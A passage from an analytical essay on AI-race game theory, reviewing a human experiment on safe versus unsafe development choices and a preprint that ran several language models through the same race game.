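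The cheat is the model's closest equivalent to a hidden type, because it looks like a careful developer until the race begins. Whether cheats survive in the population depends on the penalty, which slows both the cheat and the enforcer. In one case, the cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer wins. In another, the enforcer's speed falls to zero, so the cheat still wins, although it takes three times as long, and some cheats remain in the population. If an outside institution imposes the penalty instead, the enforcer doesn't slow down, and the results are similar.

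The model's results favor voluntary pledges only if breaking one carries a penalty, and the White House accord has none. The model assumes that a developer always notices when its partner breaks a pledge, so a cheat that could cut corners in secret might last much longer than it does in the model.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Software paired each participant with a stranger. Each played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The round payoffs and speeds were those used for the first table above, so an unsafe round moved a company half a step further than a safe one.

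After each round, players saw their own and their rival's last choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine rounds (the instructions wrongly said ten). The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner then lost all its earnings with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by its share of unsafe rounds. A loser kept its round earnings and faced no risk.

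The groups differed only in maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. The next table gives the expected totals over nine rounds for players who must be safe throughout or unsafe throughout.

| | Formula | *r* = 10% | *r* = 60% | *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 + 9 × 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | (1 − *r*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | (1 − *r*)(50 + 9 × 2) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
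| Safe against an unsafe rival | 9 × 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Mutual safe play is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *r*), which holds when the maximum risk *r* is at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *r*) ≥ 5.4, which holds when *r* is at most about 0.921. So only unsafe play is an equilibrium when *r* is below 0.515, only safe play is an equilibrium when *r* is above 0.921, and both are equilibria in between.

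At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, the payoffs are those of an assurance game. The condition from Askell and colleagues gives how confident a player must be that its rival will play safe before playing safe itself. That threshold is 68% at a maximum risk of 60% but only 3% at 90%, so nearly everyone in the 90% group should have played safe if they had been choosing between these two plans.

Real players could change course during the race, so a player could beat an always-safe rival by half a step, and win the prize, by being unsafe for just one round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the equilibria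 are to be always unsafe or to start unsafe and then copy. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy.

This is partly because, in this game, a player that starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so never risks a setback. At 90% it earns 16.6 over nine rounds, while the winner earns only 11.8 on average. Coming second might not offer this protection in a real AI disaster.

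### What the players did

The predicted column below gives the results that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports for the model with four strategies, assuming that players strongly favour whichever strategy earns more. The observed column covers the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe play | Observed unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 2% | 56.4% |

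People were much less sensitive to the risk than the theory implies. The model can reproduce rates like these, but only if imitation depends weakly on earnings and players often switch strategies at random. Fernández Domingos and Han chose those settings after the fact to fit the data, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held up. Players were no safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they were unsafe.

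The researchers added the 10% group later, after people behaved differently from the original model. In simple comparisons, this group was significantly more unsafe than the other two, although one caption in the paper reverses the direction. These comparisons are weak for two reasons. First, the groups played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Second, the tests treat the two players in a pair as unrelated, though each reacts to the other. In regressions that allow for both problems, the difference between groups is no longer significant.

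The other findings are also exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. In the main regressions, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 1.8 to 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to roughly 65–70%. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own base rate, the factor is about 1.3 and just misses statistical significance.

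The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players were safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduces a player's odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, so a player that is behind is more likely to be unsafe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression omits the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, so a lead is associated with slightly more unsafe play.

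A player who is behind and expects to lose also does best by being unsafe for the rest of the race, because unsafe rounds pay more and a loser never suffers a setback. This incentive doesn't depend on fear or on trying to catch up, but the experiment cannot separate it from the competitive pressure that Fernández Domingos and Han emphasise.

### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 preprint, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player race. Fernández Domingos and Han are among its authors, so it is not an independent replication. Each model played against copies of itself, with 60 players per model.

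Over the first five rounds, the average share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human average of 56%. The next table shows how the share varied with the maximum risk for the five models with published breakdowns. Each breakdown is based on only 20 players per risk level.

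| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, while the two GPT models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply. Almost all of its choices were unsafe at the lowest risk, and almost none were at the highest.

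People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. When the researchers grouped players by how they played the first five rounds, they found eleven common patterns, and people appeared in all of them. GPT-5-nano fell into three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time. A model's average can therefore be close to the human average even when its behaviour is quite different. A simulated industry of copies of one model would also lack the mix of careful and reckless players that the theory of hidden types depends on.

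The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move was the most useful of five facts for predicting the next choice of both people and Claude Sonnet 5. It was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's next choice, for which the gap in the race was the most useful. Even for people, predictions from these five facts were only slightly better than guessing.

It is not clear whether the seven models understood the game. The researchers report a detailed comprehension test only for an eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The larger models may do better, but the paper does not show that they do.

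Small changes in the prompt could also affect the models' choices more than the payoffs did. Telling a model that its company's executive had a high rather than a low appetite for risk raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. The models' choices are therefore better evidence of how models follow instructions than of how companies would behave.

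### Hidden types remain untested in this race

Neither study let players send messages or varied what they knew about a rival's intentions. The human players were anonymous strangers, so they were unsure what kind of rival they faced. But without a better-informed group for comparison, the results cannot show whether that doubt made them act more or less safely.

The stronger finding is that people respond to a rival's unsafe move. They may have retaliated, copied the move, or concluded that the rival was reckless. Knowing what players believed about their rivals would help to distinguish these explanations. After the race, players answered a survey question about what they had expected of their rival, but the paper reports no results from it, and the public data will leave out the written answers.

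The language-model study included prompts that described a company's executive as cooperative or adversarial. These prompts shaped the player's own outlook but gave it no information about the rival, and the paper reports no results for them.

The central claims about hidden types therefore remain untested in this setting, including whether fear spreads from a few reckless firms to the rest, how useful costless messages are, and whether costly signals can reveal a careful developer. Secret corner-cutting is also untested, because players saw every unsafe move once the round ended. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory version of Kydd's game concerns trust between players of unknown type, but it is not a technology race.

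The existing payoffs could be used to test directly how much doubt about rivals affects people's choices. Players would choose once, at a maximum risk of 60%, whether to be safe or unsafe for the whole race. Experimenters could truthfully tell one group that half of its possible rivals had chosen to be safe, and another that 85% had. Players who cared only about their average earnings would choose to be safe only if they were at least 68% sure that their rival had too, so the first group should be unsafe and the second safe. If both groups behaved alike, doubt about rivals would matter less to people than the models assume.
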